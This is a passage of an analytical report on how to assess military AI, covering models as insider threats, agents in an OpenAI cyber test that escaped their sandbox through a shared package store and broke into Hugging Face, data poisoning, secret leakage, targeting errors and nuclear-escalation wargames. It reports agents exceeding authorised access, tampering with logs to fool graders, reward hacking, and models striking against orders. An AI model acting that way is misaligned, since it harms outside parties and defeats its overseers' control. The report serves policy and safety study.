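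People inside the system may not already know the answers. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* and found deep uncertainty about the technology. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The paper concludes that leaders need better information from AI laboratories, a finding that serves OpenAI's interests because it sells to the Pentagon. The interviews concern AI's future effects more than the performance of any deployed system, so they cannot show how much testing Hale's model has had.

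When outsiders don't know the failure rate, it makes sense to compare uses by how bad a failure would be and how easily someone could reverse it, since both can be judged without running trials. A missile strike on the wrong building can't be reversed, while Hale can correct a bad fuel plan by telephoning the airfield before the squadron takes off.

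## Assessing models that act against their operators

If Captain Hale's model simply made a mistake about the pump's capacity, the error is easy to correct. She would have a harder problem if the model had opened records outside its permissions to find the figure, or had altered the log of where the figure came from. Researchers call such behavior misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers and operators did not intend.

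In a June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues proposed that the US government treat AI models that act against their operators much as it treats disloyal or careless employees. A month later, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers while being tested, which gave outsiders a real case to compare with the proposal.

### The model as an insider

American policy defines insider risk as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Pistillo and colleagues reduce this to two conditions. An insider has authorised access to information, networks, people or other critical resources, and takes actions that can damage national security. Neither condition requires malice, so both can be applied to a language model without settling whether it can have intentions. A clerk or a model that sends a secret page to the wrong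 address meets both conditions.

Models on classified networks have the access. Pistillo and colleagues also count "special understanding" of an organisation, which a model could gain by scanning an agency's computers for weaknesses. Hale's fuel planner has much less access. It can read airfield records but cannot order a truck.

For the damaging actions, the memorandum matches behaviours researchers have observed in models to categories security officers already use for people. The examples from Hale's unit are imaginary.

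| What the model does | Category for a human insider | In Hale's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Covertly reports information to outsiders ("whistleblowing") | Leak | It sends her plan to a newspaper |
| Blackmails its developer or operator | Leak | It threatens to reveal the landing date unless she cancels its replacement |
| Makes a mistake with sensitive material | Spill (an accidental disclosure) | It copies the landing date into an unclassified email |
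| Tampers with a task or system | Sabotage | It changes the pump capacities in the records |
| Copies itself to another machine | Theft or unauthorised disclosure | Its files turn up on a contractor's server |

A model could make all of these worse by covertly gaining extra permissions, lying about what it had done, or interfering with the people and programs supervising it. Human insiders do this too. Pistillo and colleagues mention Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state, and note that some insiders have hidden their actions for decades.

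Most of the evidence for the behaviours in the table comes from staged experiments, including work by Meinke and colleagues (2024), Schoen and colleagues (2025) and Anthropic (2025). Researchers give a model a task and some access, put an obstacle or temptation in its way, and record what it does. Schoen and colleagues, for example, looked for covert attempts to use a restricted tool. Pistillo and colleagues cite these studies to show that models can act this way, but do not say how often they do. They caution that a model that misbehaves in a contrived, adversarial test may not do so in deployment.

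They point to a few accidents outside the laboratory. One coding tool wiped a software company's database. Another agent misread an instruction to clear a cache and erased a user's hard drive. These are closer to mistakes than to deliberate betrayal, but they would count under a definition that includes unwitting harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July case was much larger. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. The target was Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets.

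OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring the model to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The company switched off the filters that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. The testing organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public.

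Each agent worked in its own sealed environment with no direct internet access, but all of them could request software packages from a shared internal store, which they used to get out.

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried, without success, to reach the internet through the package store. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

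On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. Axios reported on warning signs like this one in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the route they had used, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. By the end of 8 July the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

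METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents used login credentials left exposed online, then found flaws in the company's systems. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several machine clusters in under 13 hours.

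Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI, a worried customer, asked the next day whether its own data was safe. It realised its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert. A separate alert had led staff to Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board.

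Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how this grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not using such a grader, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

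The agents also exceeded limits they had identified in their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found an agent that called the attack malicious and did not take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

Some agents tried to hide what they were doing from the grader. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it examined showed clear interest in tampering with records, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful alterations. It saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two reviews may differ because they covered different material. The difference matters for classified networks, where defenders of secrecy rely heavily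 on good logs.

METR's evidence is better than anything the public has on a classified system, but it has limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had set the dates under review and could redact the published version. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. It could not run the research model itself. The transcripts were so long that it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed.

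The agents also reached systems other than Hugging Face. In May, agents doing unrelated work used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys left behind by the earlier attack and used them to take control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company concluded its safeguards had failed on alignment as much as on security. Fixing only the security flaws would leave the agents just as likely to look for new ones.

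### What this means for a closed network

The incident is a poor forecast for Hale's fuel planner because OpenAI had removed safeguards, assigned hacking tasks, and launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Most of the attackers used a model that the company never meant to release.

OpenAI later tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. When it gave agents the standing instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product, their tendency to compromise forbidden systems could fall to less than 1% of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose product is in question. Even if they hold, about seven of the 700 attackers would remain if their number fell in the same proportion. Even a few could be enough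 for a breach, because a single agent discovered the technique that opened Hugging Face's servers to the others.

The spreadsheet task is a better guide to office work than the hacking test. Suppose Hale tells an agent to finish her plan by six o'clock, but the pump capacities are in a folder that belongs to a special access programme. A well-behaved agent would report that it cannot open the folder, but a very persistent one might look for another way in, and Hale might be pleased that the plan was finished on time.

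An air gap would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face. But OpenAI also thought its test environment was isolated, and the weak point was a shared service its designers had included for good practical reasons. People on classified networks also need software updates and shared storage, and the services that provide them could have similar gaps.

An air gap also doesn't stop an agent from moving within the network, where most of the secrets are. On a classified system, the equivalent of reaching the internet might be reaching another programme's files. People without a need-to-know could then read those files, even though no data would leave the building.

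Discovery would probably be slower too. OpenAI made the connection partly because Hugging Face had publicly reported its break-in and could compare credentials. A special access programme might be unable to tell the unit running the agent that anything had happened, which would lengthen *T*, the time before someone corrects the fault.

### Rules written for people

Most of the government's insider-risk rules refer to people, and the web version of the memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues gives three examples. Section 951 of the 2017 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy, refers to "a person", as does the Pentagon's instruction on insider threats. The security manual for cleared contractors defines an insider as "personnel".

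This could affect an investigation. If Hale's account opens 10,000 files overnight, security staff will want to interview Hale. If an agent was working under her account, she may know nothing about it, and the rules may not require anyone to suspend or examine the agent. OpenAI had a similar problem because many of its agents shared one credential for the package store, which makes it harder to work out which agent did what.

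Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may be a higher risk than people because only people are covered by a working programme to catch them. This may be true, but the lack of such a programme for models isn't enough to show it. A missing safeguard lets harm go further once it starts, but comparing the total risk also requires knowing how often models and people start it.

Their three recommendations look different after the Hugging Face incident.

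- **Test models adversarially in the setting where they will work.** A fuel planner needs tests with fuel records, tight deadlines and folders it may not open. But OpenAI's agents did their damage *during* a test. Whoever runs such trials, whether a Pentagon test office or the network's owner, should not run them on a live secret network.
- **Monitor models continuously, and report and block misaligned actions.** OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June, and people then let the test continue. Its new procedure expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A military unit would find that rule hard to follow in the middle of an operation, so it needs to decide beforehand who may switch the model off.
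- **Add controls that prevent harm even when a model gets past the tests and monitoring.** OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. It now wants several independent barriers, so that one compromised service cannot open the whole network.

They also want agencies to define which behaviours would make a model lose its access, as certain conduct makes a person lose a clearance. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made that estimate after learning what to look for, and a classified programme facing an unfamiliar fault would not have that advantage.

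### How far the comparison with people goes

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. This comparison is useful for access and monitoring. A security officer can ask what Hale's agent can open, whether it needs all of that for fuel planning, and who would notice if it opened something else, all without a theory of the agent's motives. Limiting permissions and keeping independent records work for the same reasons with models as with staff.

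The comparison is weaker on numbers, because approving one model is more like clearing an entire department than clearing one officer. Suppose each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. An agency that hires 1,000 people and vets them separately can expect one dangerous employee. If it instead deploys 1,000 copies of one model, and the copies share their faults completely, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having 1,000 dangerous insiders and will otherwise have none. The expected number is the same, but the worst case is far worse. Complete sharing is too strong an assumption, because copies can receive different tasks and make different choices, as the agent that refused to join the attack did. Still, more than 90% of a large group made the same bad decision and helped one another carry it out.

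The threat of punishment also works differently on a model. Hale could lose her career, her pension and her liberty, and most people in her position think about that before they copy a secret file. A model has no career and cannot go to prison. In a test, the nearest thing to a sanction is a poor score, and even that did not reliably restrain OpenAI's agents. METR describes agents volunteering for experiments because the results might help the other agents, even though taking part would probably make them fail their own tasks.

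Investigators can test a model in ways they could never test a person. They can repeat a task, change one permission and count how often the model breaks the rules. They can also withdraw every copy, as OpenAI did when it stopped all use of the research model and its derivatives. Repeated testing doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well at work, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. But it is a major advantage over a background interview, and a programme that treated models exactly like employees would lose that advantage.

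The description of models as "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders is a good argument for including them in insider-risk programmes, but a poor guide to what those programmes should do. In a background check, for example, an investigator can learn about a person from their debts and foreign contacts, but the equivalent history for a model is its training.

### Tampering with what a model learns

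An attacker can plant misleading examples in a model's training data, which can turn the model against its operators before they receive it. This is called data poisoning. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf and co-authors raised this danger for military uses of commercial models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where an attacker can also publish. An air gap does not protect against data poisoning, because the approved model already contains the fault when it is installed.

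A poisoned model may work normally until its input contains a trigger. Hale's model, for example, might give sound advice except when a plan contains one unusual airfield code, in which case it doubles the pump capacity. If the code appears in 1 task out of 10,000, the chance that 300 randomly chosen test tasks all miss it is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%, so the evaluators would almost certainly report a clean result. At 2,000 uses a day, planners would encounter the trigger about once every five days. An attacker who knows the trigger could also introduce it at a chosen moment. Loyalties that a developer's own staff secretly build into a model would be hard to detect for the same reason.

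The OpenAI report adds evidence that training can teach a model to break rules even when nobody has tampered with it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the automated scoring rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating, and attempts to probe systems outside the task, became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model.

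The message board may have spread in the same way. OpenAI wiped the old board when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July, but research agents started new boards two days later. The company notes that it had trained these agents while the old board was in use. They may have learned the idea in training, though agents with the same tools and impossible tasks might also have thought of it independently.

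Agents can also contaminate material that others rely on. On 9 July, some of them placed an altered program in OpenAI's package store under a trusted program's name. The company found no evidence that anyone ran it. A similar problem could develop more slowly on a classified network if agents write reports there and a later model is trained on those reports. OpenAI now plans to filter machine-written training data more strictly for signs that it could teach or reinforce misaligned behaviour.

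### Models that learn secrets

A model can also disclose secrets it learned in training, even without an attacker or a rebellious agent. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials intended to test the idea first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

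Until then, the models on classified networks could read secret documents but could not be trained on them. When Hale's model retrieves a document, the system can enforce need-to-know by first checking whether she is allowed to see it. Training on a document instead makes small adjustments across the model's internal numbers. None of them is labeled as coming from the intercepted phone call, so when Hale asks why the squadron must land this week, the system has nothing to check her permissions against.

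Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, has warned about this kind of leak. According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the same story, he fears that a model could reveal something like an agent's name to military users without the required clearance. He was warning about a plan, and there is no public report of this happening. It is plausible, though, and neither an air gap nor a perfectly loyal workforce would prevent it, because someone authorized to use the model might cause the leak by asking an ordinary question.

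One solution is to train a separate model for each combination of permissions, but with ten restricted bodies of information there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Many would never occur in practice, but even a few dozen models would be expensive to train, test and keep up to date. A single model trained on all ten would be safe only for people entitled to see everything.

The other approach, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to store the secrets outside the model and let it retrieve them when needed. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, chief executive of the data company Unstructured, argues that this keeps access controls strict, because analysts can retrieve only what their jobs allow. He has a commercial interest in the approach, but his reasoning is sound as long as the permissions are correct. The model may be less useful, however. Emily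 Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a catch-22 in which too much data creates a security threat and too little makes the tool ineffective.

A sensible compromise would be to train each model only on material that all its users may see and have it retrieve the rest. This would also make mistakes easier to fix. A librarian can remove a mislabeled page from the library the same day, but if a model was trained on that page, the Pentagon may have to retrain or withdraw the model.

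## Assessing errors in targeting and crisis advice

A military AI system can cause serious harm by being wrong, even if it breaks no rules. Most publicly documented systems are decision-support tools, which propose targets, plans or assessments to a human who decides. Their mistakes hurt people only when someone acts on them, so it makes sense to trace a mistake from the data to the decision and look for points where someone could have stopped it.

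### How an error becomes a strike

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse beside an enemy airfield held missile fuel until three years ago, when its owner sold the building to a food distributor. Captain Hale's colleague, Major Lind, reviews proposed targets for a command that is about to bomb the area.

1. The intelligence database still lists the warehouse as a fuel depot, because nobody has revised the entry.
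2. A model combines the entry with a satellite image of lorries at the loading dock and labels the building a probable depot.
3. Ranking software puts the building near the top of the list. It sorts sites by how much a strike would achieve if the label were right, so an important but doubtful site can outrank a certain one.
4. Lind has ten seconds for each site. She compares the coordinates with the database, and they match.
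5. A missile hits the warehouse precisely and kills the night shift.

Lind has only compared an old record with a copy of itself, so her check is not the safeguard it appears to be. Directive 3000.09 calls for human oversight of the use of force, and the command could truthfully say that a human approved this strike. Old records are a hazard in real operations as well. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports that unnamed sources blamed outdated coordinates for the American strike on a school in Minab.

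### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with perfect records, software that searches for something rare will raise many false alarms. Suppose a classifier scans 10,000 sites, of which 100 (1%) are real targets. It flags 95% of the real targets (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the other sites (its specificity).

The classifier flags 95 of the 100 real targets and misses five. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless sites, which is 495. Lind therefore receives 590 flags, of which only 95, or about 16%, are right, even though the classifier labels 95% of all sites correctly.

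In general, if *b* is the share of sites that are real targets (the base rate), the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × *b* ÷ [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

The base rate matters enormously. The classifier is the same in every row below, and only the list of sites changes.

| Real targets among 10,000 sites | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
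|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

A supplier who tests the software on equal numbers of depots and ordinary warehouses will get the result in the bottom row. A command that then uses it to search a whole country, which nobody could do by hand, is likely to get a result much nearer the top row.

### What a reviewer can correct in ten seconds

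Lind would need about 98 minutes to get through all 590 flags at ten seconds each, or about 98 hours at ten minutes each.

In ten seconds she can reject mistakes obvious on the screen, such as a playground, a duplicate entry, or a hospital already on a list of protected sites. She cannot find out whether a warehouse has changed hands, because that takes a phone call or new drone footage. She also cannot identify the five real targets that the classifier missed, since they never appear on her screen.

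Suppose she is good at this, rejecting 80% of the false flags and only 5% of the real ones. She would then approve about 90 real targets and 99 harmless sites, so more than half of her approvals would still be wrong. For 95% of her approvals to be right, she would have to catch about 490 of the 495 false flags.

Checking a second source of evidence would help more than looking at the same evidence again. If another sensor had the same 95% rates and made its mistakes independently, approving only the sites that both had flagged would leave Lind with about 90 real targets and 25 false ones. If the second source relies on the same old database, however, it will repeat the same mistakes and increase confidence without improving accuracy.

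These figures are imaginary, because the Pentagon has published no real ones.

### Measuring automation bias

The arithmetic above assumes that Lind judges each flag on its merits, but people often rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert.

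*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best measurement in a military setting. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was sometimes wrong, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch.

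In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials where the AI was right, in which nobody could make this mistake. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

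If Lind accepted false flags as rarely as the cadets accepted wrong advice, about 41 of the 495 would still get through. But the cadets had two advantages over her. They gave their own answer before hearing the advice, whereas Lind sees the software's label first. They could also see the answer in the picture, but a photograph of a warehouse roof does not show who owns the building. On the other hand, the cadets were students doing a 12-minute survey for a tiny bit of course credit, and an officer who knows that people may die would probably be more careful.

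Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good automated advice, in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians'. These figures don't show that people distrust AI far more than they over-trust it, because they count every failure to switch after correct advice. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the cadets must have kept their first answer nearly every time the AI was right. Many of them had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

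A more useful result is that the cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). This is sensible, but an officer who wrongly believes a system is well tested will also defer to it more, and on a classified network she may have no way to check.

Other research suggests that automation bias varies a lot with the job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't, and the evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the stronger results came from paid online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, some experiments found that hurried people rely more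 on automation, while others found that they rely on it less.

We therefore can't assume that a hurried officer always defers to the machine. But even if she trusts nothing on the screen, she still has no time to make the phone call.

Better software may not solve the problem either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were constantly accurate than with ones whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct flags in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely.

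### What is known about Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used AI in its 2026 war against Iran, but has said very little about what the AI did. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the military as saying that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped it sift through large amounts of data in seconds. US Central Command said it had struck more than 6,000 targets by the third week. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives totals of more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month.

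None of these totals is a count of AI recommendations. The many articles that repeat the first-day figure are not independent confirmation of it. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), for example, takes it from the *Washington Post*.

The detailed claims about AI's role come mostly from unnamed people. Two sources told the *Post* that the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude, generated hundreds of possible targets before the attack, ranked them by importance and supplied their exact coordinates (News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). The system reportedly also analysed the results of strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays the *Guardian*'s claims that the system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for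 a strike. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the *Post*, and the Pentagon did not immediately reply.

The government's own court filings disclosed the use of Grok in Maven, so a language model almost certainly ran there during the war. The other allegations are plausible but lack similar confirmation. Nobody outside the programme knows how many of the sites American forces struck began as AI suggestions, how many suggestions the reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each, or how many approvals were mistakes.

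The first day's total is weak evidence of hasty review, because reviewers may have had weeks to check many of the system's suggestions if it produced them while planners were preparing the attack. The later pace is more worrying. American and Israeli forces struck roughly 12,000 more targets during the rest of the month, about 400 a day, and commanders must have found and approved at least some of them during the fighting.

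Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the humans may have been unable to keep up. Working as programmed does not imply accuracy, since a classifier can work as programmed and still raise 495 false flags for every 95 correct ones.

### What is known about Gaza

Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza is better known but no easier to assess. Kahn and colleagues say the two systems generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports alleged that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on a strike Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

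This point appears in a footnote and relies on a single newspaper article, so how many seconds operators spend on each case remains in dispute. If the point is correct, responsibility shifts from the operators to the commanders. A commander who lowers the confidence required for a flag will get more real targets and many more false ones, however long operators spend on each case. The public doesn't have a verified error rate for either system.

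### Setting a risk threshold before testing

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) argues that before anyone can call a system safe, somebody has to decide how many errors are acceptable for each use. In Lind's case, that means deciding how many of her approvals may be wrong before her command should stop using the software.

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk. The paper takes the idea from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks that people accept in daily life. He thought that engineers should calculate the risk and that a democratic society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf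 and Myers West complain that AI companies now both calculate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

Once a threshold is set, engineers can try to show that a system meets it through assurance, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for one defined use. For Lind's software, the argument would have to cover how old the records may be, how the classifier handles lorries outside ordinary warehouses, and how much time each reviewer gets. Changing any of these could invalidate the argument, even if the model stayed the same.

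Engineers in other industries grade a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown valve, by how often it fails when needed. The lowest grade allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and the highest only 0.001% to 0.01%. If leaving harmless buildings alone counts as a safety function, Lind's classifier fails 5% of the time and belongs in the lowest grade. By the 3/*n* bound, showing through testing alone that it met the highest grade's 0.01% limit would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

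AI companies more often rely on capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs general tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this unfavourably with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. A model that solves puzzles well may still be unable to tell a fuel depot from a food warehouse.

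They also object to treating red-teaming as a substitute for assurance. In AI, red-teaming usually means that testers try to provoke harmful outputs and the developer then adjusts the model's safeguards. Finding and fixing 50 faults, for example, does not establish how many are left or whether the remaining risk is acceptable for choosing targets. The resulting safeguards have also often been easy to break.

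The paper accuses Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to evaluate generative AI, of taking the capability route instead of starting from traditional safety engineering. It also criticises Google DeepMind for describing safety cases (documents that argue a system is acceptably safe) as a way to arrive at safety targets. In traditional safety engineering, the target must be set first, because otherwise a company could choose one that its product already meets.

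This argument about what capability tests cannot do is convincing, but the tests are still useful. If a red team discovers that the classifier mistakes food lorries for fuel tankers, the people responsible for assurance need to know. Choosing the threshold for targeting is harder, because legislators would have to state how many people they are willing to kill by mistake. They can discuss the risks of a power station fairly comfortably, since they hope it will never hurt anyone.

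### Comparing AI with existing methods

A commander could fairly reply that the software should be compared with her existing methods, which are slow and also lead to strikes on the wrong buildings. While analysts spend a day confirming the position of a mobile missile launcher, its crew may drive away or fire at a city.

Humans sometimes make matters worse by ignoring a computer. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. They also report that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000.

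Suppose a slower team of analysts examines the same 10,000 sites, finds 70 of the 100 real targets and wrongly names 99 harmless sites. The classifier finds 25 more real targets but wrongly names 396 more harmless sites. If the command struck every site on whichever list it used, the classifier would be the better choice only if missing a real target were at least about 16 times as bad as hitting a harmless site (396 ÷ 25 ≈ 16). A commander might accept that ratio when the target is a launcher about to fire, but accepting it for a fuel depot would be indefensible.

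The command doesn't have to strike every site on the list. It could use the classifier to narrow 10,000 sites to 590, then have analysts examine those slowly. That would still save a great deal of work, and the commander could use the extra time for checking. The risk is that she uses it for more strikes instead. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If a system halves the error rate but the command strikes five times as many sites, there will be two and a half times as many wrong strikes.

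Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard for AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that outperforming a tired analyst does not make a system safe enough. But a commander who must act today still has to choose among the available methods, and if she refuses to compare them, she could end up with the worse one. A new method should therefore have to meet a fixed threshold for its intended use, with evidence that it does better than the old one.

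The public evidence for the second of these is poor. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting there. The increase doesn't prove that AI was to blame, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time, but it is evidence against any claim that AI automatically makes strikes safer.

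### Escalation in simulated crises

A model that identifies a warehouse as a fuel depot is either right or wrong. Advice in a crisis is harder to assess, because if a model recommends a threat and the enemy backs down, nobody can be sure the threat was the reason. Researchers therefore put models into simulated crises and record the models' choices.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first such experiments. Eight copies of the same model each governed an invented nation for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On each turn they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three opening situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

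All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the scenario started neutral. The models tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete, and one of them, GPT-4-Base, lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues warned that their prompts had probably affected the results.

A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues extended the work to 12 later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), some models behaved deceptively or catastrophically without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Disobeying an order is closer to misalignment than giving aggressive advice is, but the summary gives no rate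 for either.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up a longer contest between newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders publicly announced an intention and chose an action without knowing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Simulated accidents occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

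The 95% figure that many people will remember is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear *signals*, such as alerts and threats. Each model crossed the more serious thresholds less often.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

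Each model filled only 14 seats (12 against rivals and two against itself), so 86% means 12 of 14 and 64% means nine of 14. The sample is too small to rank the models with confidence. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, the accident rule caused it, though the model had already chosen very aggressive actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Eight of the models' 30 options were concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Nuclear threats didn't work well, since opponents reduced their aggression only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

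GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The result still matters because a tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 a cautious adviser.

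### Why the newest results look so different

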